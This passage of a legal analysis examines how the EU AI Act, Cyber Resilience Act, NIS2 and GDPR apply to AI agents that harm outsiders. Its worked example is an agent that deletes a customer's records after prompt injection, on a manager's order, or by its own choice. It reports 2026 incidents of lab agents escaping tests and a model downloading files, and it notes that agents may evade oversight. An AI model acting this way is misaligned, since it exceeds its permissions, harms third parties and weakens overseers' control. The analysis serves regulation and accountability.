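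Article 9 also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines this as use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from the way people behave or from the system's contact with other systems, and it expressly counts other AI systems among these. So if a supplier's sales agent sends the purchasing agent a message that diverts it from its task, the provider cannot exclude the event from its risk assessment merely because no human was involved.

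The manager's order is arguably foreseeable human behaviour. People in disputes do destroy evidence, and a provider that gives an agent access to other companies' records can expect that someone will eventually abuse that access. The definition of foreseeable misuse makes no exception for deliberate acts, and an exception would exclude much of the misuse that matters most to outsiders. A provider would answer that the definition covers only predictable carelessness. Recital 65 gives this reading some support because it refers to "readily predictable human behaviour" in the context of the particular system.

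The better view is that providers must act on the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as evaluate them. Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks "identified and evaluated" under the whole of Article 9(2), which covers both intended use and foreseeable misuse. Recital 65 also calls for measures against risks from foreseeable misuse. A provider could still argue that it must study misuse without having to prevent it, because the duty to adopt measures in Article 9(2) refers only to risks identified for intended use.

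However, Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information for its users. That clearly includes risks it can reduce by restricting the system's permissions or adding an approval step, but not those it could reduce only by supervising the logistics firm's managers.

The harm must also be of the right type. Loss of the individual's personal files affects the fundamental right to data protection. It is less certain that the customer's €300,000 loss qualifies. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to property, and destroying a company's records may interfere with that right. But the Court of Justice has held since *Nold* (1974) that the right does not extend to mere commercial interests or opportunities. A provider might therefore have to consider the damage to the records but not the business the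 customer lost while the records were unavailable.

### Is the purchasing agent high-risk?

These duties fall only on the provider of a high-risk system. Gardhouse and colleagues stress that an agent is not automatically high-risk because it is an AI system under the Act. Article 6 sets out two ways a system can qualify as high-risk.

One route covers products under listed EU safety laws, and their safety components, if the product must undergo third-party assessment. A purchasing agent is neither such a product nor a safety component of one. The Omnibus also clarifies that a system used solely for purposes like automation or service efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

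The other route covers the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, which fall into eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. A system's inclusion depends on the provider's intended purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, add that human involvement does not change that purpose, so a provider cannot take an agent off the list merely by adding an approval step. A provider may claim an exemption for a system that, for example, performs only narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people.

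Several of the Commission's examples come close to the logistics business.

| System | Draft classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler that gives workers shifts according to punctuality and ratings | High-risk | It evaluates workers and affects their pay |
| Parcel tracker that reports deviations only to the employee in charge | Not high-risk | Any monitoring of workers is incidental |
| Tool that assigns deliveries by distance | Generally not high-risk | Distance is an objective criterion |
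| Tool that checks the creditworthiness of companies | Not high-risk | It does not evaluate individuals |
| Traffic-light control at a road authority that the state has designated as critical | High-risk | It directly affects road safety |

The purchasing agent resembles the systems outside the high-risk category. A private haulage business is not a road authority, and ordering packaging and fuel is not a listed use. Deleting a customer's records could cause serious harm, but the Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, which would not include deleting those records.

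The result could change if the agent orders haulage. The European Commission interprets the employment category to include some self-employed people. Its examples include software that ranks outside lawyers by response time and performance ratings. If the provider designs the purchasing agent to choose among self-employed drivers by their punctuality, the agent may well be high-risk. If it compares only the prices of haulage companies, it probably isn't. How the agent chooses haulage could therefore determine whether Article 15 helps protect the customer's database.

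A provider might respond by splitting the agent into modules, with one to choose drivers and another to read forecasts. But under the Commission's draft, linked parts of an agentic system count as a single system if they jointly serve a high-risk purpose. Parts that are genuinely separable and do not contribute to that purpose are excluded. The forecast module would probably count as part of the high-risk system if its results help decide which drivers get work.

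A different rule applies to general-purpose agents. If a provider presents its product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A provider that sells one agent for "all your office work" could therefore owe the robustness duty even to a customer that uses it only to buy packaging. Providers could avoid this by setting clear and consistent limits on use, so the rule may lead to more careful marketing but not safer agents.

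A deployer can also become the provider. If the purchasing agent was not high-risk when sold, and the logistics firm changes the agent's purpose to ranking individual drivers, Article 25 can transfer the provider's obligations to the firm.

The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also appear to still be a draft in early December 2026. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, and predicted that the text would influence how national authorities read Article 6 from 2027. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, which would be the natural place to explain whether an agent's bad strategy counts as an error.

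### Unfinished standards and later dates

Article 15 does not specify how many attacks an agent must withstand or which permissions it may have. The EU leaves these details to harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Providers may use other methods, but a provider that follows an accepted standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers.

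The standards have missed their original deadline, which Nolte and colleagues give as 30 April 2025. Nannini and colleagues report that in early 2026 the drafts on risk management, robustness and cybersecurity had still not reached public enquiry, the stage at which people outside the standards bodies can comment. The standards bodies were aiming to finish in the last quarter of 2026, and had agreed to skip a later stage for the most delayed drafts if the enquiry vote was positive.

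The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, matters most for a hijacked agent. Nannini and colleagues report that it lists agents' ability to run any code they write as a risk. They reason that a standard for systems with tools must also cover permissions set in the system's design, outside the language model. If the final text does so, it could protect outsiders in all three variants, because an agent without permission to delete records cannot easily delete them for anyone. But the draft's official subject is attacks on AI systems, so a provider could follow it carefully and still give the agent more access to customers' portals than its work requires.

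The risk management draft, prEN 18228, would require providers to consider a system's autonomy when identifying risks, which is more relevant to the agent that deletes forecasts unprompted. However, Nannini and colleagues note that systematic lists of attacks on agents appeared too late for the cybersecurity draft. They also cite a report in which The Future Society, a policy organisation, predicts that the standards will probably not fully address the risks from agents.

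The delay to the standards was one of the main reasons for postponing the duties. The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus, which postponed them, entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). Articles 9 and 15 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027, and to regulated products and their safety components from 2 August 2028.

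If the purchasing agent deleted the customer's records today, its provider would not be in breach of Article 15, even if the agent ranked individual drivers. An agent released before December 2027 may also escape the duty afterwards, because the Act exempts systems already on the market by then unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers later copies of the same type and model, so a provider that starts selling a high-risk agent in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For other agents, the exemption may not last long, since providers update them often and replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change.

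## What else does the AI Act require of those who build and run agents?

Besides requiring risk management and robustness, the AI Act imposes duties on deployers of high-risk systems, on companies that alter an AI system, and on developers of the most powerful models. So far, only the model developers' duties apply. The others start when Articles 9 and 15 do, in December 2027 at the earliest.

The logistics firm therefore owes very little under the Act today, and that will barely change in 2027 if its purchasing agent isn't high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus, rewrote Article 4, which now requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI but not to guarantee any particular level of understanding. According to the European Commission's help pages, transparency rules also apply if the agent deals with people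 or generates content. Neither rule restricts what the agent may do in a customer's portal.

### What a deployer must do

If the purchasing agent is high-risk because it ranks self-employed drivers, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the firm to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The firm must also monitor the agent and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If the firm controls the agent's input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose.

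If the firm has reason to think that using the agent as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also tell the provider or distributor and the regulator, and stop using the agent. If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider, then any importer or distributor and the regulators.

Article 26 contains no express duty to protect an agent from hijacking or to stop it from harming outsiders. The rule on input data concerns whether data suits the system's purpose, and a supplier's quotation can meet that test and still contain hidden instructions. The duty to stop using the agent does not clearly cover the manager who orders it to delete evidence, because that duty concerns risks from using the system according to its instructions for use, which the manager is presumably breaking.

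The firm does not have to tell the customer either. A deployer could promptly inform everyone Article 26 requires it to inform, and the customer might still not know what had happened to its missing forecasts. Some victims of the 2026 break-ins noticed nothing until an AI company contacted them.

Human oversight could help when the agent acts on its own, if someone is watching at the right moment. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's oversight rules are ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful results) may also lead an agent to evade oversight.

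Much of what Article 26 requires of the firm depends on the provider's instructions. If they specify that the agent must connect to other companies' systems through read-only tools, the firm has a legal duty to follow that instruction, but Article 26 imposes no such duty if the instructions don't cover permissions, even when the precaution is obvious.

### Are the duties on the right company?

One criticism of the Act is that it gives the lightest duties to the deployer, which has the most control over a running agent because it chooses the agent's tasks, accounts and permissions. The Act places most of the work on the provider. Gardhouse and colleagues criticise its reliance on providers to pass information to others. They argue that agents widen the existing gaps between what developers, providers and deployers know, and that disclosure does not solve the problem of responsibility being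 spread among many companies.

There is still a good case for placing duties on providers. A provider can fix a flaw once for all its customers, whereas a small haulage business cannot test a language model. Deployers also rely on providers for the approval steps and permission settings they are supposed to use. The Act follows the pattern of EU product safety law, which puts most duties on manufacturers. Article 26 preserves deployers' other duties under EU and national law, so complying with it does not prove that a deployer took reasonable care.

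This defence is strong for training and testing but weaker for permissions. A provider cannot know which customers have allowed the logistics firm to delete records, but the firm can find out by reading its contracts. A duty on deployers to give an agent no more access than its task requires would have been easy to meet and would have helped outsiders in all three variants.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

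Under Article 25, a deployer takes over the provider's heavier obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one that remains high-risk, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. Suppose a provider assessed a high-risk purchasing agent with read-only access, and the logistics firm then gave the agent permission to delete. The firm may have made a substantial modification. If so, it would owe the robustness duty itself.

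Agents can also change without anyone deliberately altering them, for example by accumulating memories of earlier tasks. Nannini and colleagues call this "runtime behavioral drift" and examine when it goes beyond the adaptation the provider anticipated and becomes a substantial modification. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

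The Omnibus made the original provider's role clearer. Once a new provider takes over, the original one is no longer the provider of that particular system, but it must cooperate closely. Its help must include, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

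The second item could matter a great deal to outsiders, because a provider that knows its agent works around restrictions would have to warn the company adapting it. However, the provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many providers will presumably specify this, since they lose little by doing so.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the suppliers of its model, tools and components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The purchasing agent's provider could use this rule to ask the model developer what it knows about destructive workarounds. The Omnibus added fines for breaching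 either of these cooperation duties.

### Loss of control as a risk that developers must manage

Article 55 sets the strictest duties already in force, which apply to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to Nannini and colleagues, a model falls into this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations or if the European Commission designates it. A model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in a designation, according to the Commission's help pages.

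Article 55 requires these developers to evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and keep the model and its infrastructure secure. The security duty protects the model from threats such as theft, but does not protect the computers that an agent running on it might enter.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. It is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may demonstrate compliance in other ways. Signatories must assess four risks, two of which concern agents that break into computers: *loss of control*, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and *cyber offence*, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. The European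 Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also lists both among the risks that the Act requires developers to address, so developers who do not sign the Code must still address them.

These rules fit an agent that acts on its own better than Article 15 does. The developer must look for harmful tendencies in the model whatever their cause, so nobody has to decide whether deleting the forecasts was an "error" or a "fault". The Code's list of tendencies to consider includes acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to the legally protected interests of affected persons. That describes the purchasing agent in the customer's portal quite closely. The duties also apply whether or not an agent built on the model is high-risk.

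The Code is also stronger on misuse, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that it requires extensive measures to prevent misuse and protect cybersecurity. But a manager who tells an agent to use a valid password to delete a customer's files is not carrying out a large-scale, sophisticated attack.

The protection in the other variants also depends on scale. A systemic risk must come from a model's high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. One customer's €300,000 loss does not meet that test, but a model's tendency to delete inconvenient records might if thousands of companies run agents on it. Even then, Article 55 binds only the model developer, and the Code leaves the developer to define in advance how much risk it will accept.

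The Code may still influence courts, because a claimant could cite it as evidence of what a careful developer does. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code's safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

### Do the rules cover a laboratory's own agents?

The break-ins of 2026 mostly happened during tests, and two of the Act's exclusions may cover tests. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service, but it does not exclude "testing in real world conditions".

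Lawyers interviewed about the incidents argue that the research exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The argument is strongest for a model the company has never released, so both exclusions could apply to OpenAI's research model in the Hugging Face break-in.

The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the commercial model that also took part. If a model is already on the EU market, a later test does not come "before" its release. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a different version with fewer safeguards. But Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use, and a developer that removes safeguards to measure a dangerous capability creates such a risk.

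It is also uncertain whether a test counts as testing in real-world conditions if the agent escapes. The Act defines such testing as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI and Anthropic intended their tests to be isolated, so the definition doesn't fit them well. A regulator might argue that the conditions were real whatever the company intended, but a court may hesitate to accept that because the definition refers to the test's purpose and not to where the agent ended up. A test with deliberate internet access, like the one the UK's AI Security Institute ran, comes closer to the definition, but it would still have to test the system for its intended purpose.

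The exclusion for testing should not cover an agent that writes a laboratory's software or manages its servers, because that is ordinary work. The Act treats a company's own use of an AI system in the EU as putting it into service, but much of the internal use by American laboratories takes place outside the EU. The duties on model developers depend on placing a model on the EU market. Under recital 97, they should not apply to purely internal use that is not essential for providing a product or service to others and does not affect people's rights.

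Both conditions in the recital are open to dispute. An internal agent that writes the code for a commercial product may be essential to that product, and one that breaks into a database of personal files affects people's rights. The recital does not settle whether a foreseeable effect on those rights is enough, but the better reading is that it is, since it would be odd if the developer's duty to prevent a break-in began only after it had happened.

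### What did the AI Office do about the incidents?

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has acted as though it has at least the power to request information. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July that they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic. Constantin, citing Euronews, reports that the office sent both companies formal requests for information in October because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

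In a speech on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed that the office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models, without naming the companies. Five days earlier, she had told the Act's scientific advisers that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the cases raise doubt about whether the Act covers models that escape their tests. The requests do not resolve that doubt, since a regulator can ask questions before deciding whether anyone broke the law.

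The duty to report is just as uncertain. Article 55 requires model developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which includes serious harm to property and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights, and notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined. If a database counts as property, a deletion that costs a customer €300,000 may well be serious harm.

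The Code gives a developer five days to make its first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. A developer that is slow to recognise its own agents therefore has a later deadline.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, use the same incident to argue for better rules on sharing information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate incident, known as "RubyGems", but that the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The article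 adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported.

Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. This duty will have little practical effect until the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply. None of these reports has to go to the victim.

### Who enforces the Act, and with what penalties?

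In the worked example, the AI Office would supervise the model developer, while national authorities would supervise the provider and the logistics firm. If the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the agent, the Omnibus generally makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising the agent too, with exceptions for areas such as critical infrastructure. The office then also supervises that company's own use of the agent, but national authorities still supervise other companies that use it.

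| Duty | Who owes it | Main enforcer | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | All providers and deployers | National authority | February 2025 |
| Assess systemic risks and report incidents (Article 55) | Developers of the most powerful models | AI Office | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| Cooperate with a new provider (Article 25) | Original provider | National authority, or AI Office if it also made the model | December 2027 or August 2028 |
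| Oversee, monitor and keep logs (Article 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | National authority, or AI Office if the deployer also made the agent and the model | December 2027 or August 2028 |

Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents complicate this division of authority in ways that could delay intervention. The Omnibus reduces the problem for companies that make both the model and the agent. The problem remains for the purchasing agent, because a national authority investigating the deletion may need information about a model it does not supervise.

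The AI Office's powers over model developers have applied since 2 August 2026. Officials can seek technical records, examine models, question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). These powers extend to foreign companies, because the Act covers any provider that places models on the EU market. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web says that refusing an information request or blocking a model evaluation is "finable on its own". This may be the office's most useful power for now, because it lets officials punish obstruction without first proving that a company mismanaged a risk.

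For most breaches discussed here, including breaches of Article 26 by deployers and of Article 55 by model developers, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies that breach the rules on AI systems, the maximum is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extended this concession to somewhat larger firms. If the logistics firm has a turnover of €20 million, it could be fined up to €600,000 for ignoring the instructions for using its agent. The maximum for a large model developer could be hundreds of millions of euros.

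The companies involved in the July break-ins seem unlikely to be fined for the break-ins themselves. The duties in Article 55 already applied, but the power to fine model developers began only on 2 August, and EU law does not allow retroactive penalties. That would not protect a company whose failure to report or to reduce a risk continued into August.

An outsider can prompt an investigation but gains little from a fine. Article 85 lets any person or company complain to a regulator about a suspected breach, and the AI Office can act on such complaints for the systems it supervises. The customer could complain about the deletion of its forecasts if it knows whose agent was responsible and can identify a duty that someone breached. Any fine the AI Office collects over an AI system goes into the EU budget.

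## Do EU cybersecurity laws protect outsiders from a company's agent?

Three EU laws on cybersecurity and data protection can apply to the purchasing agent even if it isn't high-risk under the AI Act. Most of their rules require a company to protect its own products, systems or data. A few impose an *outward-facing security duty*, meaning a duty to secure one's own technology so that it does not damage other people's.

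| Law | Who must comply | What they must protect | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | Their products and the data those products handle | 11 December 2027 |
| NIS2 Directive | Mainly medium-sized and larger organisations in listed sectors | The networks and systems they use | October 2024, through national laws |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations that process personal data | Personal data | May 2018 |

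### Which agents count as products?

The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements" that a company supplies commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. The Act's official text, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (European Union, 2024), defines such a product as software or hardware together with its remote data processing. Remote processing counts if the manufacturer developed or took responsibility for the software that does it, and if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. The manufacturer is the company that markets the product under its own name, which in the worked example is the agent's provider.

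An agent that the logistics firm installs on its computers is therefore a product, but an agent that its staff open only in a browser usually isn't. The European Commission made this distinction in non-binding guidance in July 2026. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the guidance includes browser extensions and other software packaged for local installation, and excludes web applications unless they support a product's functions. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), published a month before the guidance, states that most AI agents fall within the Act. That now looks too broad, because a provider can run a business agent entirely on its own servers.

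Many agents combine an installed component with the provider's servers. DLA Piper's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) suggests that the Act may cover the servers too if the component works only with them. The Act probably does not cover a model that the provider rents from a separate developer over the internet, because recital 12 excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The customer's portal faces the same danger however the provider delivers the agent, so the boundary makes little sense from an outsider's point of view.

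The Act also applies only to products that a company supplies to others, so OpenAI's unreleased research model in the Hugging Face break-in would probably fall outside it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) notes that the guidance does not count a manufacturer's internal systems, such as those it uses to build software, as remote data processing. Cline's agent for sorting problem reports may be such a system, even though an attacker apparently used it to reach Cline's customers.

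### A duty towards other people's services

Annex I to the Act lists the essential requirements that products must meet, where applicable, on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. Some would help outsiders indirectly, such as the requirements that products have secure default settings, offer attackers few points of entry and limit the impact of an incident. A provider could partly meet all three by shipping the purchasing agent with read-only access to other companies' systems.

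Part I(2)(i) expressly protects other systems by requiring that products, and any devices connected to them, do as little harm as possible to "the availability of services provided by other devices or networks". The wording does not limit the protection to the product's users or require an attacker, so it fits an agent acting on its own more easily than Article 15 of the AI Act does. Under Article 15, much depends on whether a bad choice is an "error".

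However, the requirement protects only availability. If the agent copied the customer's forecasts and left the originals in place, the requirement would not help the customer, because the portal would still be available. Deletion is a closer case, because the provider could argue that the portal stayed online and lost only its data. EU law elsewhere distinguishes the availability of data from the availability of services. But the customer has the better argument, because a forecasting portal without forecasts no longer provides its service.

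The manager's order is harder to bring within the requirement. The risk assessment must cover the product's intended purpose and its "reasonably foreseeable use". The Act defines foreseeable *misuse* separately and mentions it in the rules on user instructions. Those instructions must warn of circumstances that may create significant cybersecurity risks, but warning a manager who wants the evidence destroyed does not protect the customer.

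Other parts of Annex I give the user control over protections that an outsider might need. The integrity requirement protects data against changes "not authorised by the user", and here a manager on the user's side authorised the deletion. The user can opt out of activity logging. For a tailor-made product, the provider and a business user can agree to depart from secure default settings. The customer, whose records may depend on that agreement, has no say in it.

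Manufacturers may not release products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities", and prompt injection is a widely known weakness. The rule might keep every agent built on a language model off the market if it is read literally. But a vulnerability is "exploitable" only if an adversary could use it effectively under practical operating conditions, so a provider could argue that tight permissions make a successful injection too harmless to count as exploitable. That argument is much weaker for an agent that can delete other companies' records.

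According to Orrick, the guidance accepts that manufacturers cannot eliminate all risk, but they must judge risk against the legal standard, not their own costs or commercial strategy. If the available measures cannot adequately address a risk, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues recommend that providers begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons, which would bring the customer's portal into the assessment from the start.

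The European Commission's *Annexes for the CRA standardisation request* calls for a European standard on the outward-facing requirement. The standards listed next to it are due on 30 October 2027, six weeks before the main duties apply. No harmonised standard under the Act had appeared in the EU's Official Journal by late July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so providers could not yet rely on one to show compliance.

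### How compliance counts towards the AI Act

If the purchasing agent is both a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and a high-risk AI system, its provider can use the same cybersecurity work to comply with both laws. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act treats the agent as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement if it satisfies Annex I and the provider's declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection required by Article 15 of the AI Act. Mishcon de Reya describes this as compliance with Article 15, but Article 12 does not cover the AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness. A provider could therefore meet the cybersecurity requirement through its defences against hijacking and still have to show that the agent copes with errors and faults.

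The shortcut should not lower the standard for AI. Under Recital 51, the provider should assess attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's behaviour, including by exploiting weaknesses specific to AI. The provider should also assess risks to fundamental rights where relevant.

The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties start nine days after the AI Act's duties for the uses listed in Annex III. Both laws give older products some relief. The guidance treats a version of a program as reaching the market when the manufacturer first offers it, so later downloads of the same version do not change that date. An update may reset the date if it substantially modifies the product. Addleshaw Goddard gives the example of an update that adds externally reachable interfaces or materially alters data flows in ways the original risk assessment did not foresee. Connecting an old purchasing agent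 to customers' portals might well qualify.

### Who hears about an attack?

Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents affecting their products' security, including for products sold before the Act's main duties begin. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report later. Reports go to a national incident response team and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

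The reporting duty applies most clearly to the hijacked purchasing agent. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The provider would have to report the attack and inform affected users, such as the logistics firm, but not the customer, which is not a user of the agent.

There may be nothing to report in the other two variants. Neither involves an outside attacker exploiting a vulnerability, and they may not count as severe incidents either. An incident is severe only if it affects the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or leads to malicious code in the product or its user's systems. An agent can delete a stranger's records while still protecting its own user's data.

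Even after a hijacking, the provider can report only what it knows, and the Act does not require the logistics firm to tell the provider. Outsiders may eventually be able to help because, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated in October 2026, a later phase of the reporting platform will accept voluntary reports from anyone, including incident reports.

### Is harm by one's own agent an "incident" under NIS2?

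The NIS2 Directive (*Directive (EU) 2022/2555*, 2022) regulates organisations instead of products. Its listed sectors include parts of transport, postal and courier services, and cloud computing. Ordinary road haulage is not listed, but the logistics firm could be covered if it delivers parcels or runs cargo ships and is at least medium-sized. The agent's provider may also have duties under NIS2, since Recital 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act confirms that the directive applies to cloud services, including software that customers use over the internet. NIS2 may therefore cover the provider of a browser-based agent even if the agent falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

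Article 21 requires covered organisations to take proportionate measures to manage risks to the systems they use. They must also prevent or minimise the impact of incidents "on recipients of their services and on other services" (Springlex, 2022). The customer receives freight services from the logistics firm, and its portal is arguably another service. This duty is broader than the outward-facing requirement in the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers only availability.

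On its face, the NIS2 definition of an incident covers the deleted forecasts in all three variants. NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data, or of services that network and information systems offer. The definition does not mention an attacker or the owner of the data.

The firm's best reply is that Article 21 begins with the security of the systems the organisation uses, so an incident has to start with something going wrong in those systems. On that reading, hijacking still qualifies because the attacker corrupted the firm's own agent. The manager's order and the agent's own bad choice are more doubtful because the firm's computers worked normally throughout.

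Even on the narrow reading, the portal is arguably one of the systems that the firm uses for its operations, because the agent consults it to plan the firm's purchases. A court might hesitate to hold the firm responsible for the security of a system that somebody else runs. But the firm controls how its agent uses its own accounts there, and NIS2 requires only proportionate measures. These must include access control and follow an "all-hazards" approach that covers accidents as well as attacks.

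The reporting duty looks less helpful. Under Article 23, as set out in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter IV*, organisations must report incidents that significantly affect their own services. Considerable damage to other people can make an incident significant, so the customer's €300,000 loss may count. But the firm must notify the recipients of its services only if the incident is likely to harm the service they receive. If the lorries still arrive on time, the customer may never learn from the firm why its forecasts disappeared.

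### When an agent takes or deletes personal data

The GDPR protects individuals, so it covers the personal files on the portal but not the customer's commercial forecasts. Its main duties fall on the *controller*, who decides why and how to process personal data. A *processor*, who handles personal data on a controller's behalf, also has some duties.

Article 32 of the GDPR requires controllers and processors to take security measures appropriate to the risk. The customer is the controller of the files on its portal, so this duty falls first on the customer, although it is a victim of the intrusion. A regulator might ask why the firm's accounts could delete files at all. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a successful attack alone does not prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller must prove its measures were appropriate.

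The logistics firm can become a controller too. "Processing" includes consulting, copying and erasing data, so the agent processes the individual's files as soon as it opens them. In the misuse variant, the firm decides through its manager to delete evidence. If that evidence includes personal data, the firm is very likely a controller and has no lawful basis for the deletion. A manager acting purely for private purposes might be the controller instead.

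Even when the agent acts on its own, the firm has set the purpose, clearing the mismatches, and chosen an agent as the means. The firm could object that nobody there decided to touch personal files, but a regulator should be reluctant to accept this, because a company could then avoid responsibility by not checking what its agent does.

In the hijacking variant, the attacker chose the purpose of the deletion, so the firm's responsibility under Article 32 would depend on whether it was already processing those files, for example because the agent routinely read them. If it was, the firm had to protect that processing against foreseeable attacks, including prompt injection.

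If the agent downloaded the files, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in one of Anthropic's tests, and they contained personal data, the firm would also need a lawful basis to keep the copies and would have to secure them. It would generally have to inform the people concerned within a month, because it did not collect the data from them. These duties come from processing the data, even if nobody at the firm wanted it.

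The GDPR's notification rules cover accidental as well as unlawful destruction of personal data, if it results from a breach of security. The controller must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless a risk to individuals is unlikely. It must also tell the individuals if the risk is high. The person whose files the agent deleted could learn of the deletion this way, but the duty to notify would normally fall on the customer, whose portal held the files, and the customer cannot report a deletion it has not noticed. Processors must alert their controllers, but the logistics firm in the example is not the customer's processor, so that rule does not require it to tell the customer.

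### Fewer reports under the Digital Omnibus?

A single attack can require separate reports under all three laws. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* points out that the laws have different thresholds and recipients, and that their deadlines are only superficially similar. The wider Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025 alongside the changes to the AI Act, would create a single entry point for reports under several laws, including NIS2 and the GDPR.

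The proposal would also give controllers 96 hours instead of 72 to notify a data protection authority, and would require notification only when the breach is likely to create a high risk for individuals. Neither change would require the logistics firm to tell the customer what its agent had done. The authority might also never hear about the individual's lost files, because a loss that costs €1,500 to put right may not count as a high risk.

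## Who can claim compensation under EU law?

The individual in the worked example has a stronger claim than the customer, even though the customer lost two hundred times as much. The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives private individuals a strict liability claim for destroyed data but gives businesses no claim, so the customer has to rely mainly on national law, which varies by country and usually requires proof that someone was careless. Of the regulatory laws that apply to the agent, only the GDPR contains its own right to compensation.

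### When the new rules start

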